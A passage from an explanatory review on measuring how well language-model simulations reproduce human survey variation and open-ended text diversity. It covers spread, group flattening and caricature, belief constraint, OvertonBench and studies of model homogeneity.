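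Adding random noise to the original GPT-4.1 twins' answers would have done about as well as fine-tuning. Raising the spread from 63% to 93% this way would have multiplied the variance by (0.93 / 0.63)², or about 2.2, while the useful part stayed the same size. Recovery would have fallen from 4.31 to about 2.0 points, compared with 1.71 after fine-tuning. The calculation is rough, because the two figures average over questions in different ways, but it suggests that the added spread contained little or no information about the people. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same calculation gives 3.7 points, far more than the 0.52 that remained after fine-tuning.

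Fan and colleagues' results for the fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini point to the same conclusion. On their larger set of questions, fine-tuning left the SD ratio unchanged at 0.76 but lowered the correlation with the matching person from 0.203 to 0.058, the lowest of all 13 versions.

Raising the temperature involves a milder version of the same trade-off. In the megastudy, the twins explained 4.4% of the variance at a temperature of zero and 3.1% at the default of 0.7.

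A wider spread doesn't always come with lower accuracy, though. With the same text personas, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a wider spread than GPT-4.1-mini and a slightly better score on individuals, explaining 6.2% of the variance instead of 5.3%. Two fine-tuned models also aren't enough to show that every kind of training has this effect, but they do show that an evaluator can't infer one property from the other.

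Testing a fine-tuned model on studies it was trained on can hide the problem. The SocSci210 model was trained on 170 studies, with another 40 held out. One version explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations in the training studies but only 0.7% in the held-out studies. GPT-4o-mini, which had no such training, explained 1.5% in the first set and 1.8% in the second.

### When the right people matter

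Some uses need the right distribution but not the right individuals. For example, the number of participants an experiment needs grows with the variance of their answers. With an SD ratio of 0.63, the simulated variance is only 40% of the real one, so a researcher relying on it would recruit 40% of the people needed. A simulation with the right spread would avoid this error even if it assigned every answer to the wrong person. The right distribution is also enough to estimate how many customers would pay more than a certain price, or to check whether nearly everyone will pick the top answer on a new questionnaire.

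For these purposes, though, there is little reason to build twins, because asking a model for the share of people who would give each answer takes less compute and has often been more accurate.

Individual fidelity is necessary when somebody acts on a particular twin's answer. Suppose 200 of a company's 1,000 customers would buy a new product, and a simulation correctly predicts 200 buyers but picks them at random. The sales forecast is correct, but if the company sends samples to the 200 predicted buyers, only about 40 of them would buy the product. Individual fidelity is also necessary for filling in a participant's missing survey answers and for an AI agent that negotiates on somebody's behalf.

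Sorting people is an intermediate case. To find the 100 customers most likely to buy, the company needs twins in roughly the right order, even if their answers are too close together. Twins whose answers vary too little but correlate highly with the real customers' answers would be more useful here than twins with a wide spread and a low correlation.

Comparing groups and studying how traits are related also require the right people to differ. If a sample has equal numbers of women and men, and 60% of the women and 40% of the men support a policy, randomly reassigning the answers leaves total support at 50% but moves support in each group to about 50%.

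## Differences within and between groups

A simulation can also match the human total when its groups differ far too much and the members of each group hardly differ from one another. Suppose two groups of equal size score as follows on an attitude scale from 1 to 5:

| | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Average of group A | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Average of group B | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| SD inside each group | 1.2 | 0.7 |
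| Variance within groups | 1.44 | 0.49 |
| Variance between groups | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Total variance | 1.48 | 1.49 |
| Share explained by group | 3% | 67% |

The law of total variance connects these figures:

total variance = average variance within groups + variance of the group averages

Among people, the variance within each group is 1.2², or 1.44. Both group averages are 0.2 from the overall average of 3, which adds 0.2², or 0.04. In the model, the group averages are 1 point from 3, and the variance within each group is only 0.49. The total variances are almost identical, so the SD ratio is 1.00. But group membership explains 3% of the variance among people and 67% in the model (this share is called eta-squared). If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random member of group B outscores a random member of group A 59% of the time among people and 98% of the time in the model.

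Flattening means that differences between groups are smaller in the model than among people, and caricature means that they are larger. The model in the table caricatures the two groups and also has too little variety within each. Some researchers also call this lack of variety within groups "flattening", which makes published results look more contradictory than they are.

Wu and Bodhwani give an example of group errors that cancel out. Among people, 80% of one group and 20% of another choose option A, and a model reverses these percentages. The groups are equally large, so 50% choose option A overall in both cases. The overall total variation distance is therefore zero, although it is 0.6 within each group. Eta-squared does not reveal the error either, because group membership explains 36% of the variance both among people and in the model. Evaluators can find such a reversal only by comparing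 the model's answers for each group with that group's human answers.

### How much a persona decides

A persona combines many groups, so *Answering the persona, not the person* measured how much of the variance in answers the whole persona explains. The study used 14,000 respondents to the European Social Survey, 500 from each of 28 countries. Each persona listed 31 of a respondent's answers: their country, nine facts about their circumstances and 21 personal values, such as how much they care about following rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini answered 15 other questions from the survey as that person.

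For people and for each model, the researchers fitted a regression that predicts answers from the 31 attributes, and tested it on respondents it had not seen. To put the results in the same units, they divided every variance by the human variance on the same question:

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Remaining variance | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
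| Total variance | 1 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

Gemini's total variance corresponds to an SD ratio of about 0.93, so its overall spread looks nearly human. But the persona accounts for more than three times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and the remaining variance is less than a third as large. As a result, simulated people with the same persona seldom disagree, though real people with the same persona often do.

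The models relied on the persona more heavily than people's answers justify, and they used it less accurately than the regression fitted to human answers. Their answers correlated with those of the matching person at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.44 for the regression, which had the same information.

One reason is that the models gave the most weight to whichever attribute was closest in meaning to the question. On personal responsibility for reducing climate change, country accounted for 32% of what the persona could predict about people's answers, and caring for nature for 25%. In GPT-5-mini's answers, caring for nature accounted for 62%. The effect was most extreme on whether children should learn obedience. In both models, the persona alone produced 1.22 times the total variance of human answers, compared with 0.23 times among people.

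Measurement error might explain part of this gap, because it makes any persona look less informative about people. If European answers are as repeatable as the American ones that Ahn and colleagues studied, where 61% of the variance was stable, the persona would explain about 31% of the stable variance among people, up from 19% before the correction. The figure for GPT-5-mini is 88% after a similar correction for the model's random variation. On a typical question, more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers would have to be noise to close the gap.

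Running the model repeatedly doesn't make up for the missing variation. When the researchers asked 1,000 of the GPT-5-mini personas each question three times, the variance between runs was only 12% of the human variance that the persona leaves unexplained.

Removing information didn't help either. When the researchers left out the three attributes with the most influence on each question, the variance explained by the persona fell by about half. Total variance also fell, by about 30%, and the share of personas giving the most common answer rose from 45% to 55%, although we might expect answers to be less predictable and more varied with less information.

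The prompt's layout may have contributed to these results. The personal values always came last, directly before the question, and the researchers did not test another order. The prompt also told the model to play a "consumer", an odd role for questions about trust and religion. Both models are small by current standards, so the exact figures may not hold for the strongest models.

### Differences between countries

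An evaluator who wants to know only whether a model preserves the differences between countries can use a simpler measure. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, start by averaging all countries' answer shares on a question, with equal weight for each country. They then calculate the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each country's shares and this average:

cultural divergence = average JS divergence from the all-country average, over all countries and questions

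cultural divergence preservation (CDP) = model's cultural divergence ÷ human cultural divergence

A CDP below 100% indicates flattening, and one above 100% indicates caricature. The percentages exaggerate the error, though, because for small differences, JS divergence grows roughly with the square of the difference. If a model's differences between countries are half as large as those among people, its CDP is about 25%.

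To test the measure, Chae and colleagues altered real survey answers by a known amount. They moved each country's shares towards or away from the average:

new share = average share + γ × (country's share − average share)

Setting γ to 0.8 shrinks every difference between countries by a fifth, and CDP on World Values Survey (WVS) questions fell to 62%, close to 0.8² (64%). With γ = 1.5, CDP rose to between 231% and 254%. Setting γ to 0 makes all countries identical, but the JS divergence between the altered and original WVS answers was only 9% of that between a typical model's answers and the originals. On a personality test, it was 2%. Ordinary distance measures can therefore barely detect the complete loss of differences between countries, because models' other errors are so much larger.

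The same researchers then compared three ways of simulating respondents, using four open models. Two methods gave the model detailed personas, and the third said only that the respondent was born and lives in a particular country. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B on six WVS questions in six countries. The last column takes the square root of CDP to estimate how large the differences were, with the human differences set to 1:

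| What the prompt contained | JS divergence from people | CDP | Approximate size of differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% | 2.1 |
| One-line persona, expanded into a profile | 0.123 | 61% | 0.8 |
| Attributes drawn from a fixed list | 0.085 | 27% | 0.5 |

Drawing attributes from a fixed list flattened the differences between countries most in all eight combinations of model and survey, with a CDP between 14% and 59%, even though it had the lowest JS divergence in six of them. Naming only the country exaggerated the differences in all eight, with a CDP between 184% and 501%.

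Both errors probably come largely from how the methods work. The fixed list gives every country the same mix of personalities, beliefs and lifestyles, so simulated Kenyans and simulated Germans are mostly the same apart from their country label. This improves the spread within each country, which accounts for most of the ordinary distance, but limits how much countries can differ. When the prompt names only the country, every simulated Kenyan gets the same prompt, so their answers tend to cluster on one or two options. If Germans' answers cluster on a neighbouring option, a small difference in averages separates the two groups almost completely.

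CDP has a serious weakness because it doesn't depend on which country gave which answers. If a model swapped Kenya's and Germany's answers, its CDP would still be 100%. Chae and colleagues suggest either a distance that accounts for the order of the answers or a check on whether the model ranks the countries as people do. Only the ranking check would detect the swap, because any measure that adds up the countries' distances from the average gives the same total regardless of which country is which.

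Each simulated country had 300 respondents, so sampling noise would make countries differ slightly even if the model treated them identically. The low CDP figures may therefore understate the flattening. The evidence also comes from only a few countries, and one of the four models, Llama 2, dates from 2023.

### Do models flatten groups or caricature them?

Researchers have reported both errors, and *When Synthetic Users Fail* gives the strongest evidence of caricature. It compares four Claude and Llama models with two surveys by measuring the difference between the model's and the human eta-squared, the share of variance explained by group membership. In the US survey, political views explained about 1.5% of the variance in confidence in banks among people, but up to 67% in a model. For attitudes to gender roles, they explained about 10% among people and 60–69% in the models.

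Claude Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated the differences between groups even when its overall fit was good. When it stated probabilities for the US questions, its average JS divergence from people was only 0.017, but its median eta-squared was 10 percentage points too high. The smaller Claude model exaggerated group differences less.

The error could easily mislead a company that uses simulated respondents to choose its customers. The study looked for the group with the strongest attitude on each question, and with single answers, Sonnet picked the wrong group in 50% of US cases and 72% of international ones. In one example, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 percentage points on whether government should take more responsibility for providing for everyone, but the gap was 74 points in a simulation.

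Small samples account for some of this. Even if answers have nothing to do with group membership, the group explains some variance by chance:

eta-squared expected by chance ≈ (number of groups − 1) / (number of respondents − 1)

The study simulated about 100 respondents per question, so seven political groups would explain about 6% of the variance by chance. Chance adds almost nothing to the human figures, which came from the full surveys. Chance can't explain a figure of 67%, but it could account for a good part of the median excess, which was only about 3 to 14 points, depending on the model, survey and prompt. A small simulation would also often pick the wrong group when the real groups barely differ, even if the model were perfect.

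Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, measured the spread within groups and the differences between them separately. They gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 WVS respondents, covering age, education, occupation, continent, social class and immigration status, and asked 55 questions. A value of 1 in the table matches people:

| Model | Spread within groups | Differences between groups |
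|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.49 | 1.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.57 | 1.40 |
| QwQ-32B | 1.04 | 1.77 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Six of the seven models produce too little spread within the groups they simulate, and four of those six also exaggerate the differences between groups (Llama 3.1 70B only slightly). The smallest Llama model produces too little variation both within and between groups. QwQ-32B has about the right spread within groups but exaggerates the differences between them the most.

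Two evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about GPT-5.1. Its groups differ slightly less than real ones do, so an evaluator who compared the gaps between groups would report mild flattening. Suppose group membership explains 5% of the variance among people, and treat the figures in the table as ratios of SDs. GPT-5.1's variance between groups would be 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.045, and its variance within groups would be 0.95 × 0.55², or 0.29. Group membership would then explain about 13% of the model's variance, more than twice the human share. An evaluator who measured this share, called eta-squared, would report stereotyping, although the gaps between groups had not grown. For Qwen2.5-72B, where the gaps did grow, the same calculation gives 26%.

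Zhong and colleagues also let the models infer the same facts from an invented chat about careers or investments. The chats reduced the differences between groups in all seven models, which made the groups less caricatured. The researchers say the chats preserved individuality better, because the answers were less often pulled towards the average for the respondent's group. But the spread within groups fell further in six of the seven models, including a drop from 0.57 to 0.38 in Qwen2.5-72B.

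Whether a model flattens or exaggerates a difference also depends on the question. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas with 26 attributes each, including a low, neutral or high level of each of five personality traits. The models then filled in a standard personality questionnaire. The researchers measured the gap between high and low personas with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the SD within the groups. For Qwen3-32B, d averaged 13.7.

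Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, where d is usually between 0.1 and 0.5. That comparison is too harsh, because the personas were high or low on the trait that the questionnaire measures. Sorting people by a normally distributed trait and comparing the top third with the bottom third would give a d of about 4. Qwen3-32B's gap is still more than three times as large.

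When the same personas judged 131 moral scenarios, their political views explained only 0.2% of the variance in Qwen3-32B's answers and at most 0.5% in any model's. With 1,144 personas, an attribute with five categories would explain about 0.35% by chance. The result shows that a model can greatly exaggerate the effect of one attribute while another has almost no effect on its answers. It doesn't prove that the model flattened a real difference, because the researchers had no human answers to these scenarios.

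The European data are a clearer case because human answers are available for every question. In units of human variance, country accounted for 0.060 among people and 0.037 in GPT-5-mini, while personal values accounted for 0.072 among people and 0.351 in the model. GPT-5-mini therefore understated differences between countries and exaggerated differences between people with different values on the same 15 questions.

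*Answering the persona, not the person* also reports how much a model's answer rises for each one-point rise in the human answer predicted from the persona. A value of 1 means that the differences between personas are the right size, and a higher value means that the model exaggerates them. Gemini averaged 1.15, but its value was 2.0 for trust in other people and 0.28 for interest in politics. Both models described most personas as "quite interested" in politics (80% for Gemini and 89% for GPT-5-mini), which left little variation for any attribute to explain.

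These results suggest that models exaggerate group differences when the persona mentions something closely related to the question or linked to it by a stereotype, and otherwise tend to give everyone similar answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues also found an effect of training, with base models shrinking group differences and post-trained versions roughly doubling them. An overall verdict on whether language models flatten or caricature people is therefore not very useful. For each question and grouping, evaluators should report the SD ratio within groups, the size and direction of the gaps between groups in both human and model answers, and how far the model's answers for each group are from that group's human answers.

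### Links between answers

When a persona determines too much of each answer, it also makes answers to different questions too strongly correlated. Suppose the answers to two questions both follow the pattern in the opening table, with group B scoring higher on each, and are unrelated within each group. The correlation between the two answers then equals the share of variance that group membership explains, which is 0.03 among people and 0.67 in the model. The simulated answers could lead a researcher to conclude that the two attitudes belong to one ideology, although they are nearly unrelated among people.

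Political scientists use "constraint" to mean how tightly a person's beliefs fit together. In *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, Barrie and Cerina (2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running US survey, on 52 attitude questions. They estimated the correlation between every pair of questions, then used these correlations to measure how much of the variance a single underlying dimension can explain and how strongly all the answers depend on one another.

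The simulated respondents had substantially more constraint than people. When Barrie and Cerina removed the part of the correlations that the persona's demographic traits explain, constraint fell much further in the models than among people, as we would expect if the persona produced most of the correlations. The models also placed too much weight on the main dimension and missed some weaker patterns in human opinion, such as combinations of views that don't follow the main political divide.

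*Answering the persona, not the person* found the same problem in Europe. Its measure, the effective number of dimensions, would be 15 if the 15 answers were unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.67 for people, 5.03 for Gemini and 5.31 for GPT-5-mini. The models answered each question in a separate request, so they could not adjust their answers to match earlier ones.

We can turn these figures into typical correlations, because for 15 questions:

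effective dimensions = 15 / (1 + 14 × average squared correlation)

The typical correlation between two answers is therefore about 0.20 among people, 0.38 in Gemini and 0.36 in GPT-5-mini. Suppose half the public supports each of two policies. With a correlation of 0.20, 40% of people support one policy and oppose the other, compared with only 31% at a correlation of 0.38. A campaign looking for people with mixed views would find too few of them in the simulation.

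Noise matters more for this comparison than for the one about personas, because random errors in people's answers weaken the correlations between those answers. If 61% of the variance in each answer is stable and the errors are independent, correcting for noise raises the typical human correlation from 0.20 to about 0.32 and lowers the number of dimensions in people's answers from 9.7 to about 6. Gemini ran at a temperature of zero, so its figure of 5 needs little correction. Human inconsistency could therefore explain much of the apparent gap between Gemini and people. GPT-5-mini's answers vary between runs, and correcting for that would lower its figure from 5.3 to about 4, leaving a clearer gap between it and people.

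The right comparison depends on the purpose. A simulation meant to reproduce survey data should include the noise, because real survey data contain it. A researcher who wants to know how people's settled beliefs fit together should correct for the noise in both the human and the simulated data.

Simulated publics may also look too ideological simply because models make too many personas politically engaged. Bang and colleagues connect the problem to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 argument that most people's political beliefs are only loosely connected and that tight links are concentrated among the politically engaged. In the European survey, 55% of people said they were hardly or not at all interested in politics, compared with 5% of Gemini's personas and 8% of GPT-5-mini's. If models write everyone as an engaged citizen, the personas' answers would plausibly be as closely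 linked as an engaged citizen's.

Making the answers less connected would not solve the problem alone. On the personality questionnaire, Xiao and colleagues found that a role-playing model, MiniMax-M2-Her, varied in more independent ways than people did, scoring 22.3 on a measure of complexity, compared with 14.4 for people. But only 6% of people had at least one persona about as close to them as their nearest fellow respondents were.

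To check whether a language model adds anything, evaluators can compare it with a Gaussian copula, a statistical method that generates artificial respondents. These respondents reproduce the share of people who chose each answer and approximately reproduce the correlations between questions. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, a copula scored higher than the best of 37 language models at every sample size tested. The copula has an obvious advantage because it uses human answers to the same questions, which also means it can't be applied to new ones. But if a simulation scores lower than the copula on existing questions, evaluators don't yet have good reason to trust it to combine answers correctly on new ones.

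## Variety in open-ended text

The measures described so far need a fixed list of possible answers, such as the five points on a scale. Stories, arguments and advice have no such list. Two replies can make the same point without sharing a sentence, while "the city should ban cars" and "the city should not ban cars" differ by one word but have opposite meanings. Evaluators therefore have to decide what counts as a different answer before they can measure how much the answers vary.

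### Five measures and how they can mislead

Suppose a survey finds four views on closing a city centre to cars. 40% of people support it for the sake of cleaner air, 30% oppose it because shops would lose trade, 20% want it only at weekends, and 10% care mainly about access for disabled drivers. Three models each answer the question ten times:

- The repeating model makes the clean-air argument in ten different wordings.
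- The matching model gives the four views in the human proportions, but always words each view the same way.
- The inventing model gives each human view once, plus six that nobody in the survey holds, such as reserving the streets for horses.

The evaluator first groups together answers that express the same view in different words. Coverage is the share of human-held views that appear at least once in the model's answers, and validity is the share of the model's answers that express a view people hold. The effective number of distinct answers is the number of equally common views that would have the same entropy as the observed answers, calculated as 2 to the power of the entropy in bits. For the people in this survey, it is 3.6.

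Average semantic distance skips the sorting. A program turns each text into an embedding and calculates the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and usually near 0 for unrelated texts. The distance is 1 minus the similarity. Suppose that it is 0 for identical texts, 0.15 for two wordings of one view and 0.30 for two different views:

| Measure | Repeating model | Matching model | Inventing model |
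|---|---|---|---|
| Different wordings | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Average semantic distance | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| Coverage | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Validity | 100% | 100% | 40% |
| Effective number of views | 1 | 3.6 | 10 |

The repeating model looks more varied than the matching model when wordings are counted, although the repeating model's answers all express the same idea. The inventing model comes first or ties for first on every measure except validity. If the evaluator had compiled the list of views from the models' answers instead of from a survey, the inventing model would cover all ten views and the matching model only four.

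None of these measures shows whether the views common among people are also common in the model's text, so an evaluator who wants the model to match human proportions also has to compare the human and model shares of each view, for example with total variation distance.

The way replies are sorted into groups also affects how varied they appear. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, asked 15 models for metaphors about 12 topics. One clustering method produced 22 to 41 groups of metaphors per topic, while another produced 6 to 17. Replies that list several ideas can also inflate the count. For metaphors about time, the effective number of comparisons was 6.2 across all replies, but only 1.9 among replies that gave a single metaphor.

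Embeddings avoid the sorting but match readers' judgments only roughly. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, had eight people judge the similarity of 90 pairs of replies. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning. Comparing the replies sentence by sentence, with the same embedding model, raised this to 0.61. The correlation with similarity of form, such as length and use of lists, was only 0.14, which could be due to chance. One pair had an embedding similarity of 0.85, but people rated its overall similarity 2 out of 5.

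### OvertonBench

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents OvertonBench, a test of coverage, meaning how many of the views people hold are represented in a single reply. The researchers recruited 1,208 people in the United States, matched to the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Of the 60 questions, 15 were about political disputes and 45 were about values in areas such as work, religion and family.

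Each participant answered three questions, so about 60 people answered each question. Participants wrote their own view, then rated how well replies from eight models represented it, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"). They also voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

A clustering program uses these votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, and each group defines a view. This way, nobody has to judge whether two differently worded statements mean the same thing. A view counts as represented if its group gives the reply an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the share of groups it represents, averaged over the questions.

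The eight models' average scores ranged from 0.35 (Gemma 3 27B) to 0.41 (DeepSeek V3) out of 1. A model that represented exactly one view per question would score 0.17. Together, the eight models scored only 0.69, counting a view as covered if any of them represented it. On gun control, seven of the eight models represented none of the six groups.

The researchers also calculated a version that weights each group by its size. The average rose to 0.48, but a model that represented only the largest group on every question would have scored 0.52, and only DeepSeek V3 scored higher. No model was best on every type of question. OpenAI's o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the others, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others.

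Some of the "views" rest on very little data, because the program split the 60 or so people per question into as many as 19 groups, some with a single member. On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 represented one of six groups, and that group was one person (1.7% of respondents). A one-person group counts as represented if that person gives a rating of 4, whereas a large group's average reaches 4 only if most of its members are satisfied.

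A high score doesn't show that views appear in the right proportions. On climate policy, o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 each represented one of four groups, so both scored 0.25, but o4-mini's group made up 80% of respondents and DeepSeek R1's only 5%. The weighted score reflects that difference, but neither the weighted nor the unweighted score measures how much space or support a reply gives to each view. A reply that presented an 80% view and a 5% view as equally popular could still get a full score if both groups felt represented. The test also uses only one reply from each model per question, so it doesn't measure how replies vary between users.

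Human ratings are expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also built an automated version. Gemini 2.5 Pro predicts each participant's rating of a reply from what that person wrote and how they rated the other models' replies. On the 15 political questions, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average. Averaging the person's other ratings gave an error of 0.70, so the model improved on that only slightly.

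To test how the automated version would handle a new model, the researchers replaced the human ratings of one model with predictions, ranked all eight models again, and repeated this for each model. The new rankings had an average correlation of 0.88 with the human ranking. This is weak evidence for the automated version, because seven of the eight scores in each ranking still came from people. Placing the replaced model at random each time would still have given an average correlation of 0.84. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26, mainly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet moves from seventh place to first. The automated version is therefore not a reliable way to choose between models.

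### Sameness within and between models

*Artificial Hivemind* examined variety across replies. Its main analysis used 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot conversations, and each of 25 models answered every request 50 times. For 79% of model-request pairs, the average embedding similarity between replies was above 0.8. Replies from different models were almost as similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases to advertise phone cases.

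The study's best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the 1,250 replies seemed to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

Schaeffer and colleagues challenged both the example and the baseline, partly by reanalysing replies from 43 of the original models. They found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters. The river appeared in 90% of the original replies and weaving in 3%. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested, so the example overstates how repetitive the models are in general. The replies about time were still repetitive, since a 90% share for one metaphor is more concentrated than two clusters of similar size would be.

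The challenge to the baseline matters more. *Artificial Hivemind* compared the similarity of replies to the same request with that of replies to unrelated requests, which is typically about 0.11. Any two relevant replies to the same request would be far more similar, because they share a topic and vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Some repetition remains after this correction, but much of the apparent sameness came from answering the same request.

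Another of the study's statistics is the number of different models behind the 50 most similar replies to a request, which averaged about eight. It would be one if every model wrote in its own way and about 22 if the models were interchangeable. The figure is hard to interpret for a similar reason, since nobody knows what it would be for 25 people.

The lack of human replies is the largest gap, because people have compared time to a river for thousands of years and might do so as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors but suspected that most submissions came from language models. A revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the two clusters only as visually prominent regions of the plot and states that replies to unrelated requests are not a matched baseline.

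The finding that models repeat themselves still holds despite this dispute. However, the original study does not establish that they are less varied than people, and the similarity between models depends heavily on the measure. Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on a scale where 1 means replies from different models are as similar as replies from the same model, and 0 means they are no more similar than random pairs. The models scored 0.91 when similarity was measured with embeddings but 0.34 with BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words. They tended to make similar points in different words.

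Trends over time differ between measures too. Qiu and colleagues followed five families of open models from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of content and style. Replies from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures, becoming more alike on 17 of them. Replies from different models became less alike on 14 of the 21 measures that changed, although by embeddings the models moved 10% closer together. Some of the largest increases in difference were in vocabulary and in how replies begin and end, which won't help somebody who wants different ideas. Most of the models were small or inexpensive, so the leading models may have changed differently.

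### Comparisons with people

One-word answers avoid the problems of both embeddings and sorting, because two answers either match or they don't. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models 96 questions, such as "Name a tree", eight times each. When asked to name a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. For 28 of the 96 questions, at least 80% of the answers were the same word. When asked to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

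Models that didn't give the most common answer usually gave the second most common one. For example, when models were asked for a condiment, 91% of the answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard". Using several assistants instead of one would therefore add little variety to answers like these.

For 20 categories, Parikh could compare the models' answers with those from an older psychological study in which people listed as many examples as they could. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average, but only 36% of people's first answers. In the 14 categories with full human data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models, counting one vote per model, and 8.9 for people. When asked for fruits, 14% of people named orange first, but only 3 of the models' 828 answers were orange.

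The people were American students from around 2004, and a broader group would probably have varied more. The result is still narrow, since these 20 categories tend to have an obvious typical example, and naming a tree is very different from writing an essay. The one-word format does not seem to be the cause, because "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh let the models answer at any length. Studies of creativity tests have found similar results. According to the summary in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), Wenger and Kenett found that models' answers were much more alike than people's, even after controlling for the answers' structure.

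In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) compared what models and people consider important in a text. They used 120 web pages on which people had highlighted sentences for their own purposes, usually without seeing anyone else's highlights. Eighteen models ranked the sentences on each page by importance, and the researchers kept the top fifth.

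On a typical page of 70 sentences, that means 14 sentences each. Two readers shared 4.1 of their 14, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 8.7. Part of this overlap arises because both people and models favour sentences in certain positions and of certain lengths. After the researchers subtracted that part, two readers shared 0.6 sentences, the two leading models 2.8, and a typical pair of the 18 models 1.3. Pairs of small models agreed about as much as pairs of readers did.

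The comparison favours agreement among the models in two ways. The models all received the same instruction, while the readers received none. The researchers also used each model's top choices but a random selection of each reader's highlights, because readers don't rank what they highlight. When Nakayashiki and Watanabe selected the two leading models' sentences in the same random way, the models' agreement fell by 40%, to about 1.7 sentences. A similar fall would leave a typical pair of models agreeing on about 0.8 sentences, close to the readers' 0.6. The evidence that models agree more than people is therefore much stronger for the leading models than for models in general. This evidence also covers only which sentences models select, and models that select the same sentences might still write about them differently.

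### Writing with a model's help

If a model gives many writers similar suggestions, their texts may become more alike even if each text improves. Judging the texts one at a time would miss this effect, so researchers randomly give some writers access to a model, then measure how similar different authors' texts are within each group.

In an early experiment by Padmakumar and He (2023), summarised in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026), people wrote argumentative essays alone, with a base model, or with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. Writing with InstructGPT made different people's essays more similar and reduced the variety of words and content. Doshi and Hauser (2024) found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026).

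A recent randomised experiment did not find that access to AI made students' essays more alike. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic and write an essay of about 500 words. Half the sessions allowed AI, with GPT-4o open in the browser, and about 70% of the students in those sessions used it. A detector classified 22 percentage points more of the text from the AI sessions as AI-generated, and graders rated those essays 0.34 standard deviations higher. But the average similarity between essays rose by only 0.003, from 0.788, which was not statistically significant. A week later, when all the students wrote without AI, there was still no clear difference in similarity.

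Contractor and Reyes suggest that their essay questions allowed many valid answers, while brainstorming leads people to the same AI-suggested ideas. That doesn't fit well with Doshi and Hauser's result, since stories are at least as open-ended as essays. How the students used AI may explain more, since most asked it to explain concepts and only 29% had it draft text. For a random pair of students with access, the chance that both had it draft text is about 0.29², or 8%. Even if such pairs were 0.05 more similar than other pairs, average similarity would rise by only 0.004. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that access to AI did not make the whole class's essays much more alike, but it doesn't rule out a substantial effect among students who had AI write for them.

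The similarity of 0.788 without AI also shows why a single average is a poor test. Students with the same topic all received the same introductory article, so their essays had much in common from the start. Evaluators could learn more by sorting each essay's arguments into positions and counting the different positions in each group of students.

Evaluators should also measure ideas and wording separately, because a model can change one without the other. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* describes an analysis of 880,000 texts in which language models left the core content the same but made the writing more uniform and less complex. If a model edits finished drafts, they can measure how much different authors' texts differ from each other before and after editing.

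The effect may also differ between groups of writers. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites evidence that AI help shifts culturally distinct ways of writing towards the styles that the model represents most strongly. If 10% of authors write in a distinct style and editing removes it, the average distance between all authors' texts may barely change. Evaluators should therefore also compare how far and in which direction each group's texts move.

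## How post-training narrows the distribution

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that base models imitate survey respondents better than the assistants made from them, which suggests that post-training removes variety. Post-training usually has up to three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In preference training, it learns to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each gets a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward may come from a model trained on human ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a maths answer is right.

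### The reward formula

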